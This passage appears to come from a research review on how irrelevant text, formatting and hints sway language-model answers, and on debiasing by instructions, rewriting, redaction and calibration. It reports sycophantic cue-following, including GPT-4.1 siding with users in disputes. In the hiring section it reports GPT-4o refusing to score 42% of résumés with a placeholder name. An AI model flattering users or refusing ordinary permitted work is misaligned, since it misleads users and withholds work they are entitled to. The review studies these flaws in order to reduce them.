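*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how the effect changes with model size in two older families of open models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. It fitted $E(N) = aN^b$, where $E$ is the rise in the distracting word's score and $N$ is the number of weights. In Cerebras-GPT, the exponent $b$ was −0.33 for false statements that contradict the answer, −0.14 for related true statements, +0.09 for unrelated statements and +0.22 for random words. A model ten times larger is therefore about half as sensitive to a false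 statement and about 65% more sensitive to a random word. Pythia showed the same split.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so comparing the distracting word's score with the correct word's is more informative. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, with 111 million weights, including a random word in the prompt doubled that word's odds relative to the correct answer. In the largest, with 13 billion, it multiplied those odds by about nine. For related statements, the factor fell from about 300 in the smallest model to less than two in the largest.

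Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy more but are also better at filtering out inappropriate information, and that the filter works only on meaningful text. They did not look inside the models, so this explanation is untested. Their largest model is small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models.

The pseudo-word experiment of Zhang and colleagues suggests that copying is not the only reason irrelevant text changes answers, though it does not identify another. Their random strings share almost nothing with the question or the answer options, so raising the scores of those strings should not favour one option over another. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 classify GPT-5.4's mistakes on questions where its accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were mistakes in calculation, and on SimpleQA 96% were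 wrong facts. The model could not have copied these errors from the random strings.

### Attention heads that carry a hint to the answer

Some irrelevant text, such as "I think the answer is B", contains a possible answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) searched for the attention heads that carry this kind of cue to the model's choice. They used four kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example showing the same question with a wrong label.

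Their main tool was activation patching. Suppose a model answers A, but switches to B when the cue is present. The procedure is:

1. Run the question without the cue and store each head's output at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins.
2. Run the question with the cue and confirm that the answer is B.
3. Run the cued question again, but replace one head's output at the last token with the stored output.
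4. Check whether the answer returns to A.
5. Repeat this for many flipped questions and calculate the share of answers that return.

If the answer returns, the cue's effect depended on that head's output, because nothing else was changed directly. Gupta and colleagues ranked the heads this way and then patched the top eight together, almost entirely on flips they had not used for the ranking. Patching these heads reversed 69% to 92% of the flips in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

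The four kinds of cue also act through some of the same attention heads. In the two models they tested, Gupta and colleagues chose heads using only three kinds of cue, and patching those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips caused by the fourth. One correction might therefore reduce several biases. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, though, the effect was spread over more heads.

They divide the heads into readers and writers. A reader is a head whose strongest attention most often falls on the letter of the suggested option. A writer is a head that reverses many flips when patched but usually attends to other tokens. The names suggest that readers pick up the letter and pass it to writers, which push the answer towards it.

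The evidence for a relay is much weaker than the evidence that the heads matter. Heads are labeled readers based only on observed attention, and a head may attend to the letter B because the model is already about to choose B. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, patching any single reader head reversed almost no flips.

Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in the small Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when the researchers also held the writers at their values from the cued run, so the readers' influence passed through the writers. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and 3 with the writers held, so the writers also pass on the influence of other heads.

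The heads matter less outside multiple choice. When models answered in their own words, patching the heads reversed 16% of the flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching random heads worked nearly as well. When a user challenged a correct answer in a second message, patching reversed more of the changes, 75% in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A simpler explanation is that models follow cues when they are unsure. Low confidence does help predict which answers will flip. Given one answer that flipped and one that did not, the model was less confident about the flipped one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To test whether low confidence causes the flips, Gupta and colleagues changed the models' confidence by adding a vector to their activations. Raising confidence did not reliably reduce cue-following, which fell in 7 of 13 settings and rose in the other 6.

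The heads also remain after a model is trained to ignore cues, and they still carry most of the cue errors that are left, as Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*.

### A systematic shift in the model's outputs

A dash in place of a colon contains neither a hint nor a word that could serve as the answer. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for changes of this kind. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model, $\delta x$ the change that a new format or a typing error makes to it, and $M_i$ one of the model's outputs, such as the score of the label "surgeon". The output then changes by

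$$f_i(x, \delta x) = M_i(x + \delta x) - M_i(x)$$

In a nonlinear network, these changes often do not average out to zero over many harmless variations. For example, if $M(x) = \max(0, x)$ and $x = 0$, changes of +1 and −1 give outputs of 1 and 0, so the average output rises by 0.5 although the average change in the input is zero. Zhou and colleagues call the average change in output, $\mathbb{E}[f_i]$, perturbation-induced bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found this bias in a large proportion of the 4,096 internal features they measured.

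They also prove a limit on how far an output can move. With probability at least $1 - \phi$, a random variation of each of $m$ prompts changes the output by less than

$$\epsilon = C + \sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\phi}}$$

on every one of them. $C$ is the largest average shift for any prompt, ignoring its sign, and $V$ is the largest variance. Making the output less variable reduces only the square root. If $C$ is large, the guarantee stays weak.

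The correction they derive is to subtract a number $b_i$ from the output:

$$M_i^*(x) = M_i(x) - b_i$$

The best constant to subtract is midway between the smallest and largest average shifts. If the shifts run from 1 to 3, subtracting 2 lowers $C$ from 3 to 1. If they run from −2 to 2, the midpoint is already 0, so subtracting a constant can't lower $C$.

Whether this improves the answers depends on how the shifts relate to the decision threshold. Suppose a model answers "surgeon" for scores above zero and "nurse" for scores below it:

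| Average effect of the variations | Score for a nurse | Score for a surgeon | Value of subtracting a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 | Not needed |
| Both scores rise | 1 | 5 | Restores both answers |
| The scores move together | −0.5 | 0.5 | Helps one answer at the other's expense |
| The scores move apart | −4 | 4 | Not needed |

If both scores fall, adding a constant works the same way. Zhou and colleagues observed all of these situations. On tasks with two possible labels, they found a constant that met their criteria in only 7 of 23 combinations of model, task and type of variation.

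A more flexible correction predicts the shift from the prompt's representation:

$$b_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + \beta_i$$

They fitted the weights $w_i$ to pairs of original and altered prompts using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. This requires access to the model's weights but no correct labels, and it barely increases the running time.

They tested it on three open models and nine classification tasks, chosen because the models did well on the original prompts and worse on the altered ones. The table shows average results for format changes. Losses are percentages of the original accuracy, with every label counting equally.

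| Model | Accuracy lost to format changes | Share of the loss recovered | Change on original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |

Llama's average is low because of one task, where the formats lowered accuracy only slightly and the correction lowered it further. On Llama's other five tasks, the correction recovered 58% of the loss on average. For typing errors, invisible characters and stray markup, it recovered between 51% and 66% of the loss across the three models, but it also lowered accuracy on the original prompts by 16.4% for Llama and 12.8% for Olmo.

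The correction helps most when format changes greatly reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B on 24 tasks without selecting for those that format changes had harmed. Format changes lowered accuracy by 19 points or more on four tasks, and the correction restored 14 to 31 points on each. On the 12 tasks with smaller losses, the correction raised accuracy by at most 6 points, and on one it lowered accuracy by another 25. Format changes improved accuracy on the remaining eight tasks, and the correction reduced it on five of those.

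These experiments intervene on the scores that determine the answer, so restoring the scores perfectly would restore accuracy whatever had gone wrong. The experiments are useful because they show that a linear formula can predict much of the change in the scores. The cause of that change is still unknown, though a preliminary test on Qwen suggests that text changes do their damage in early layers. For question answering, arithmetic and summarisation, a correction in layer 0 or layer 8 recovered at least 63% of the lost performance, while the same correction in layer 32 made every result worse.

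Zhang and colleagues simulated pseudo-words that changed the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. The simulation did not reproduce the tendency of answers to change more when the model is uncertain, so such a uniform shift does not explain the pseudo-word results.

### What training contributes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

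Zhang and colleagues tracked how pseudo-words affected OLMo-3-7B-Instruct during its training, using the intermediate versions that its developers publish. Instability appeared during pretraining and grew as the model improved. It rose sharply at the start of midtraining, a later training phase that uses selected data, and then settled at a lower level. Supervised fine-tuning increased it substantially but changed accuracy only modestly, and preference training increased it again.

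They also compared two other models before and after post-training, by the average size of the change (INS) and the loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions (WTD):

| Model | Accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5% | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, post-trained | 73.8% | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5% | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B, post-trained | 78.5% | 8.4 | 40.7 |

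These comparisons are observational. Low initial accuracy keeps WTD low, so improving accuracy may explain part of the rise in WTD during pretraining and in gemma-4-12B. Qwen3.5-9B provides clearer evidence because its accuracy hardly changed.

Differences in prompt format can also distort comparisons between base and post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues gave post-trained models their own chat format and base models a generic one, so the format changed along with the training. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested could hardly answer questions in chat format, so they gave few correct answers that a cue could overturn. In that format, post-training seemed to make four models more likely to follow cues. In plain text, which base models can also handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four. The further rise during OLMo-3's preference training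 is harder to explain this way, because the model was already a chat model by then.

Gupta and colleagues tested directly whether post-training causes models to follow cues. They copied the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into Tulu-3, a post-trained model. If post-training had built cue-following into those weights, the copy should have reduced it. But the model gave the suggested answer on 81% to 82% of the test questions, compared with 80% before. Post-training may still have changed other weights that affect cue-following.

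They then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no cues. In chat format, the fine-tuned model gave the suggested answer on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of questions, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Learning to answer in chat format was enough to bring out a tendency the base model already had, so removing sycophantic examples from the training data would not prevent it.

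Reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons, though often only slightly. On the main set of questions, the cue raised the probability of the suggested option in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 by about 5 percentage points more after reinforcement learning than before. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues took the attention weights in six middle layers from one version of the model (before or after reinforcement learning) and used them in the other version on the same prompt. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the version that supplied the weights, in both Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. Their first control test in Tulu-3 failed because random sets of layers that included the main writer's layer had just as large an effect. New random sets that avoided the reader and writer layers moved the cue's effect less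 than 30% of the way. This is causal evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the cue's effect largely through attention in the middle layers, but it covers only one pair of versions from each model family.

The choice of training data may also matter. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3 that started midtraining from the same point but used different data. The version trained on question answering and general text had a WTD of 20.0, and the one trained on code, mathematics and reasoning had 16.1, at similar accuracy. They call this comparison observational too. It is closer to an experiment than their comparisons between stages because the versions share a starting point, but each data mixture had only one training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

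## Correcting through the prompt: instructions and rewritten inputs

The simplest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be fair or to ignore a feature. Cotta and Maddison tested six such instructions. The shortest asks for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. The longest warns that using demographic information would be illegal and asks the model to imagine a profile without that information.

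None of the six worked reliably. On the nurse-or-surgeon task, the plain request for an unbiased answer slightly raised the measured gap between women and men in all three models tested, for example from 0.160 to 0.184 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increases this small could easily be noise, but there is no sign of the intended decrease.

An instruction like this relies on the model's own notion of bias, which might be closer to demographic parity or to equalized odds. The model also has to work out what it would have answered without the information.

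Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions each, one for every combination of two genders and four races. A ninth, blind version mentioned neither and used "they", which shows how the model answers when it really lacks the information. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, in log-odds of "yes".

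| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions often made "yes" more likely for everyone, so part of this distance is not discrimination, and the average differences between groups mostly shrank. A large distance also may not change the decision. If the log-odds fall from 8 to 4, the probability of "yes" only drops from 99.97% to 98%. But the instructions sometimes reversed the bias in a particular scenario. GPT-4.1 favoured men for a scholarship without an instruction, and women when asked to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender and race.

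Instructions against sycophancy can overshoot in the same way. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning, and labelled one side as the user's. On average, GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by 9.3 in log-odds. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side by 5.9.

Similar failures occur in other tasks. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models marked students down for their writing style even though the prompt told them not to. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several prompt-based strategies and found that none consistently stopped models' existing biases from carrying over into their answers.

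### Matching the instruction to the question

A fixed instruction can also improve accuracy on some questions while lowering it on others. Some questions in BBQ, a benchmark about people from different social groups, give too little information, so the correct answer is "unknown". Others state the answer in the text. Bae, Choi and Lee (2025), in *DeCAP*, instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat all groups equally and to choose "unknown" when information was lacking. Accuracy rose from 32% to 85% on the unanswerable questions but fell from 85% to 57% on the answerable ones, because the model answered "unknown" too often.

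DeCAP therefore chooses the instruction separately for each question:

1. A model answers the question and gives a reason.
2. A program measures how many words the answer and question share with the background text. If the overlap is low, it treats the question as unanswerable, on the theory that the model had to invent its reason.
3. Depending on the result, the program adds an instruction either to choose "unknown" rather than guess, or to give the answer that the text supports.
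4. A model writes a neutral sentence about the situation, guided by similar examples from a collection of sensitive questions with acceptable responses. The program adds this sentence too.
5. The target model answers the expanded prompt.

The word-overlap test correctly classified 88% of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. When Bae and colleagues simply asked Llama 3 whether a question was answerable, it correctly classified 94% of the unanswerable questions but only 34% of the answerable ones.

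Across eight models, average accuracy on BBQ was 47% with no correction, 58% with the best fixed instruction and 70% with DeCAP. Nearly all the gain came from choosing the right instruction, since DeCAP still reached 69% without the neutral sentence. The neutral sentence mainly made the remaining errors less likely to follow stereotypes, halving the average bias score from 4.3 to 2.1.

DeCAP suits BBQ particularly well because every BBQ question has an "unknown" option and is either clearly answerable or clearly not. A hiring decision has no such option. The models tested were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and are now old.

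A newer approach is to intervene while the model is reasoning. *Wait, am I Being Fair?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error called deductive stereotyping, in which a model applies a statistic about a group to an individual, so that the argument looks logical but the conclusion is biased. The paper's method inserts phrases into the reasoning to steer it towards fairness, and uses an automated search to find effective ones. This requires control over the text the model is generating, which many commercial services do not give their users.

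### Why one rewritten input is not enough

One can also change the gender in the text instead of asking the model to disregard it. Swapping the gender in every biography does not work, because it only reverses the gap. Suppose a model answers "surgeon" for 92% of male surgeons and 80% of female ones. If a program swaps the genders first, the model will answer "surgeon" for 92% of the women and 80% of the men.

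Choosing the new gender at random solves this problem. Half of the women's biographies and half of the men's now describe a man, so both groups should get a rate of about 86%.

But equal rates do not guarantee that the male and female versions of a biography get the same answer. Rewrites of the same biography can differ in wording. One might say that someone "led operations" and another that they "worked in the operating theatre", and the model might answer "surgeon" to one and "nurse" to the other. Suppose a biography leads to "surgeon" in 90% of its rewrites, whichever gender the original had. If we rewrite the male and female originals independently, the two answers will differ 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote over three rewrites of each original reduces this to about 5%. If the biography leads to "surgeon" in only half of its rewrites, the answers will differ half the time, and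 voting does not help.

The same kind of rewriting can achieve more during training, because training changes the predictor. With unlimited data and accurate rewrites, the predictor is trained on every variation of a biography in both genders with the same label, and learns to give the same answer to both. At test time the predictor is fixed and receives only a few rewrites of one biography.

### Out-of-context prompting

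Cotta and Maddison's method, out-of-context prompting, accepts this limit and aims for stratified invariance, which means equal rates within groups defined by the stratifying variable $S$. It uses the language model both to rewrite the text and to answer the question:

1. Obtain $S$, or ask the model to predict it from the text.
2. Ask the model to rewrite the text so that a reader cannot infer the attribute. The prompt casts it as an expert in hiding protected content and gives it $S$ as secret information, which it may use but not state.
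3. Pick a value of the attribute at random and ask the model to write it into the text. This prompt casts it as a writing assistant adding something the author forgot.
4. Put the new text into a fresh prompt with the original question and record the answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and take the majority answer.

The instructions for each of the two rewrites have three wordings, and the program picks one at random to make the rewrites more varied. Removing the old value and inserting the new one are separate steps because a model that does both at once may leave in subtle references to the old value.

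For example, a biography might read "Maria has spent ten years in the operating theatre. She trains junior colleagues." The true occupation is unknown, so the model first guesses one, such as "surgeon". It then rewrites the text to begin "This person has spent ten years in the operating theatre". If the random draw is "male", the next version might begin "Mario has spent ten years", and the model decides whether Mario is a nurse or a surgeon. Two more rounds might produce another man and a woman. If the three answers are "surgeon", "surgeon" and "nurse", the final answer is "surgeon".

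Each sample takes three model calls, so three samples take nine, compared with one for an ordinary prompt. If the model has to predict $S$, that adds one more call.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $X(z)$ be the text that would exist if the attribute had the value $z$, $h$ the model's way of answering, and $Z^+$ the randomly chosen new value. Cotta and Maddison's Theorem 1 states that the answer after rewriting, $\hat{Y}_{\text{aug}}$, satisfies stratified invariance. For every group $s$ and answer $y$,

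$$P_s(\hat{Y}_{\text{aug}}(z) = y) = P_s(h(X(Z^+)) = y)$$

The original value $z$ does not appear on the right, so it cannot affect the rate.

The proof averages over all the original texts in a group. If the rewriter produces each new text $x^+$ with the correct probability given the original $x$, then

$$\sum_x P_s(X(z^+) = x^+ \mid X(z) = x)\, P_s(X(z) = x) = P_s(X(z^+) = x^+)$$

Rewriting all the women's biographies in a group as men's gives the same mix of texts as if those women had been men. Rewriting the men's biographies as men's gives that mix too, so the distribution of the model's answers doesn't depend on the original gender.

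This requires three assumptions:

- The text and $S$ together reveal the original value of the attribute. This is plausible for gender in a biography full of names and pronouns, but less so for the race of someone mentioned in a short online comment.
- The rewriter produces new texts with the correct probabilities. Cotta and Maddison call this their strongest assumption, because training data rarely contain both versions of the same text.
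- The new value is independent of everything else. A random number generator ensures this.

The theorem does not require $S$ to be an adjustment set. That condition matters only for checking the result on ordinary data.

### What the experiments found

Cotta and Maddison tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B. Besides the biographies, they used online comments, product reviews, yes-or-no decisions about people, and clinical notes in which the model had to detect alcohol abuse regardless of whether the patient had a job. Some datasets had several attributes, so there were nine tasks per model and 27 settings overall.

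Out-of-context prompting lowered the SI-bias, the largest gap in any group, in 23 of the 27 settings. Two of the others were ties. The best instruction, which asked the model to think about how to avoid stereotyping and to stick to the details in the question, lowered it in 14. By Cotta and Maddison's count, asking the model to think step by step lowered it in 13. Averaging their published figures over the nine tasks gives these values:

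| Model | Standard prompt | Best instruction | Step by step | Out-of-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On the biographies, the SI-bias fell from 0.160 to 0.102 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.104 to 0.083 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.166 to 0.064 for Llama. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step worked just as well on this task and took two calls instead of four.

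A method could remove bias by destroying the information in the text, since a model that answers at random treats everyone alike. Cotta and Maddison checked for this with the F1 score, which combines the share of "surgeon" labels that are correct with the share of surgeons the model finds, averaged over both labels. F1 changed by at most 0.05 on average, and the worst change was 0.10, for GPT-4 Turbo on online comments. The fairness instructions lowered F1 more, and less predictably. The yes-or-no decisions have no correct answers, so nobody can rule out a loss of useful information there.

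### Getting closer to the same answer for each person

In theory, the more information $S$ contains, the closer stratified invariance comes to giving each individual the same answer. Cotta and Maddison tested this using semantic leakage, a term from *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) for language models' tendency to produce text that reflects unrelated meanings in the prompt. When told that a man likes koalas and asked for his favourite food, GPT-4o-mini suggested a eucalyptus salad.

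The experiment used invented people who differed in three background facts, such as whether a person likes pineapple or had a grandfather who abused alcohol. Each fact had two possible values, giving eight kinds of person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a paragraph about each kind of person for each value of an irrelevant feature, such as whether the person likes koalas, rabbits, mice or monkeys. GPT-4o-mini then chose the person's favourite food from a list. The score was the share of the eight kinds of person for whom the answer was the same for all four animals. Two other tasks asked for the person's occupation, with favourite colour or food as the irrelevant feature.

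Out-of-context prompting beat the standard prompt on all three tasks, even when $S$ contained only one of the background facts. The score generally rose as $S$ included more of them, although not at every step in the task that linked food to occupation. The score never reached 100%, which Cotta and Maddison think is probably because the model does not rewrite texts with exactly the right probabilities. With eight kinds of person per task, one changed result moves the score by 12.5 percentage points, so small changes mean little.

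### How strong the evidence is

The sample sizes limit what any single result can show. As with the biographies, each rate comes from only about 50 cases in any task where $S$ has two values. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50} + \frac{p(1-p)}{50}}$$

which is 0.10 if the true rate $p$ is 50% and 0.06 if it is 90%. In 17 of the 23 settings that improved, the improvement was smaller than 0.10. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on the biographies, 0.021, corresponds to about one biography in 50. The error ranges published with the results are mostly below 0.01, so they cannot include the uncertainty from the choice of examples.

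Some of this noise probably cancels when two methods answer the same questions. The overall count is also more convincing than any single result. If the method had no effect and the settings were independent, the probability of 23 improvements and two deteriorations would be about 1 in 100,000. The real probability is higher because the models shared datasets, but chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

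Majority voting does not explain the drop in bias either. GPT-4 Turbo was sampled only once per question because of the cost, and its bias still fell in eight of nine tasks.

A bigger concern is that the model predicted $S$ from the original text in the experiments on biographies, comments and clinical notes. If the word "she" makes the model guess "nurse", the rewriter receives this biased guess and an instruction to keep the text recognisable as a nurse's biography. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that $S$ stays the same when gender changes.

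The rewriter is not supposed to state the guess, but its rewrite may still reveal it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a second copy of the model, asked which of two stories went with the word, chose correctly 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 50% by chance. One story written with the secret word "violin" described an elegant stringed instrument. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models wrote about something so different that the avoidance itself was a clue.

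A short rewrite leaves less room for such hints than a story. Holtzman and West found no leakage in one-line jokes, and clear leakage in only one of five models when they asked for a five-paragraph essay. Cotta and Maddison also calculated the SI-bias with the true occupations, so their results already include any harm from leaked guesses. Comparing runs with true and predicted $S$ would show the size of that harm.

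The three main models date from 2023 and 2024. Cotta and Maddison found similar benefits in Qwen1.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, but these are equally old. Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. Newer models might rewrite text more accurately, which would help. They might also have less bias to remove, which would make the ninefold cost harder to justify.

### Hiding the attribute

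A simpler method only removes the attribute, so the model answers from a text that does not mention gender. This takes two model calls, or one if an ordinary program can do the removal.

When a prompt is redacted, the original text must not remain in the conversation. Christian and Mazor gave the models a scenario, followed by a version without race and gender, and asked them to consider only the second. They compared the results with blind answers, which the models give when they see only the redacted version in a new conversation. The systematic differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers were even further from the blind answers than with no correction. The average distance from the blind answers was 3.81 in log-odds for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1.

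Christian and Mazor also let the models do this themselves, through a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. The models rarely used it. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it in 24% of cases, and a third of those calls still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the blind copy's answer, both models usually adopted it, and their answers came much closer to the blind ones.

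In the disputes, the blind version called the two sides "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted the blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not, so some sycophancy remained. A developer can avoid this by returning the blind verdict instead of letting the first model overrule it.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared removing names from résumés with instructing models to ignore them. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10 under male and female names. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a female name. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not significantly change this difference. Removing the name eliminated almost all of it, which was inevitable because the two versions differed only in the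 name.

Replacing the name with a placeholder marked "private person" unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model's safety filter. They did not test other placeholders, such as "the candidate", which might avoid the problem.

Sometimes the attribute matters to the answer, and hiding it would do harm. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds phrases in which users describe themselves, such as "I am a teenager", and uses a model to check whether the question needs them. It deletes only the irrelevant ones before another model call produces the answer. On four benchmarks, this reduced the variation in performance between 18 user identities by an average of 77%. The effect of an instruction not to use the person's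 identity ranged from a 73% reduction in this variation on one benchmark to a 32% increase on another.

The variation was often small to begin with. For Llama-3.3-70B on a test of common misconceptions, accuracy for each identity differed from the average by about 0.9 percentage points, and the method reduced this to 0.15. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the 500 rewritten questions they checked. In one error, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

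### What remains after the name is gone

Real texts contain many other clues. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a classifier could often guess the gender of the people in their biographies even after names and pronouns were removed. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, showed that such clues can affect decisions. They took 100 neutral résumés from Singapore and added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering that hinted at one of four ethnicities and two genders. Models could infer ethnicity from language alone, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Deleting every such detail would also remove qualifications that some employers need, such as the ability to speak Malay.

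A language model can add new clues about a person's gender when it writes a text. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralised the gendered forms of German job titles. A simple classifier based on word frequencies still identified the gender of the original name 83% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The résumés showed almost no trace of whether the name was German or Turkish.

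Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to recover gender from a text does not prove that a hiring system will discriminate. But their result shows a weakness in any method that asks a model to remove an attribute it can read, including the first rewrite in out-of-context prompting. The model may delete "she" and still choose different words than it would have chosen for a man. A model that writes résumés does not need the name, so the name can be left out of its input. When the original text already contains the attribute, a program that deletes names and pronouns by fixed rules will not add new clues, though it will miss subtle ones.

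### Rewriting for steadier wording

Rewriting can also make a model less sensitive to how a user phrases a request. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt. For example, it turns "fix the code" into a request to debug it according to syntax standards. They tested the program on six kinds of task and had another model score the responses from 1 to 100. The standard deviation of scores across wordings fell on all six, by 23% to 53%. The average score rose on four of them, including code and logic puzzles, but fell from 78.9 to 72.6 for creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 for health questions.

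Some of this consistency comes from narrowing the request. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt asks for a Python function that sorts a list, and the improved version specifies the QuickSort algorithm. The responses vary less because the improved prompt specifies a detail that the user left open.

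## Correcting scores and internal activations while the model runs

Instructions and rewrites change only the text a model reads. A user with more access can also correct the scores the model gives to possible answers, its choice of words, its activations or even its weights.

| What the correction does | Access it needs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the average score over many inputs | Label probabilities | Almost none |
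| Averages over formats or option orders | Label probabilities, or just the answers if they go to a vote | One run per format or order |
| Penalises labels with unstable scores | Label probabilities | One run per altered copy of the input |
| Has a second model check each word | Control over the text while the model writes it | About one check per word |
| Resets part of the activations | Activations that the user can read and overwrite | A small calculation at every layer |
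| Updates the weights during use | The weights, and the means to train them | Several training steps whenever a risk score is too high |

Users who see only a model's text can still take a vote or check the words.

### Subtracting the average score

A prompt can bias a model towards one label regardless of the input. Zhao and colleagues, who found in 2021 that reordering the examples in a prompt changed GPT-3's accuracy, proposed measuring this bias with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A". Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". Suppose "N/A" gets 70% for "positive" and 30% for "negative", while a film review gets 60% and 40%. The review's scores become 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative", so its label changes to "negative".

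But "N/A" is not always free of content. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model may label them a match. On this task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the small version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%. With random words instead of "N/A", accuracy fell to 65.6%.

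Their own method, Batch Calibration, estimates the preference from real inputs. Let $C$ be everything in the prompt except the input, including the instructions, the solved examples and the format. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the estimated preference for label $y$ is the average score

$$\hat{p}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x^{(i)}, C)$$

and the corrected answer for input $x_i$ is the label with the largest remainder:

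$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{y}\left[\,p(y \mid x_i, C) - \hat{p}(y \mid C)\,\right]$$

Suppose a model gives four inputs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "yes". The average is 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no".

| Probability of "yes" | "Yes" minus its average | "No" minus its average | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.15 | −0.15 | Yes |
| 0.8 | +0.05 | −0.05 | Yes |
| 0.7 | −0.05 | +0.05 | No |
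| 0.6 | −0.15 | +0.15 | No |

With two labels, the method moves the cut-off for "yes" from 50% to the batch average. If the true answers are two "yes" and two "no", in that order, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. If every true answer is "yes", accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the method cannot distinguish a prompt that favours "yes" from a batch in which "yes" is usually right.

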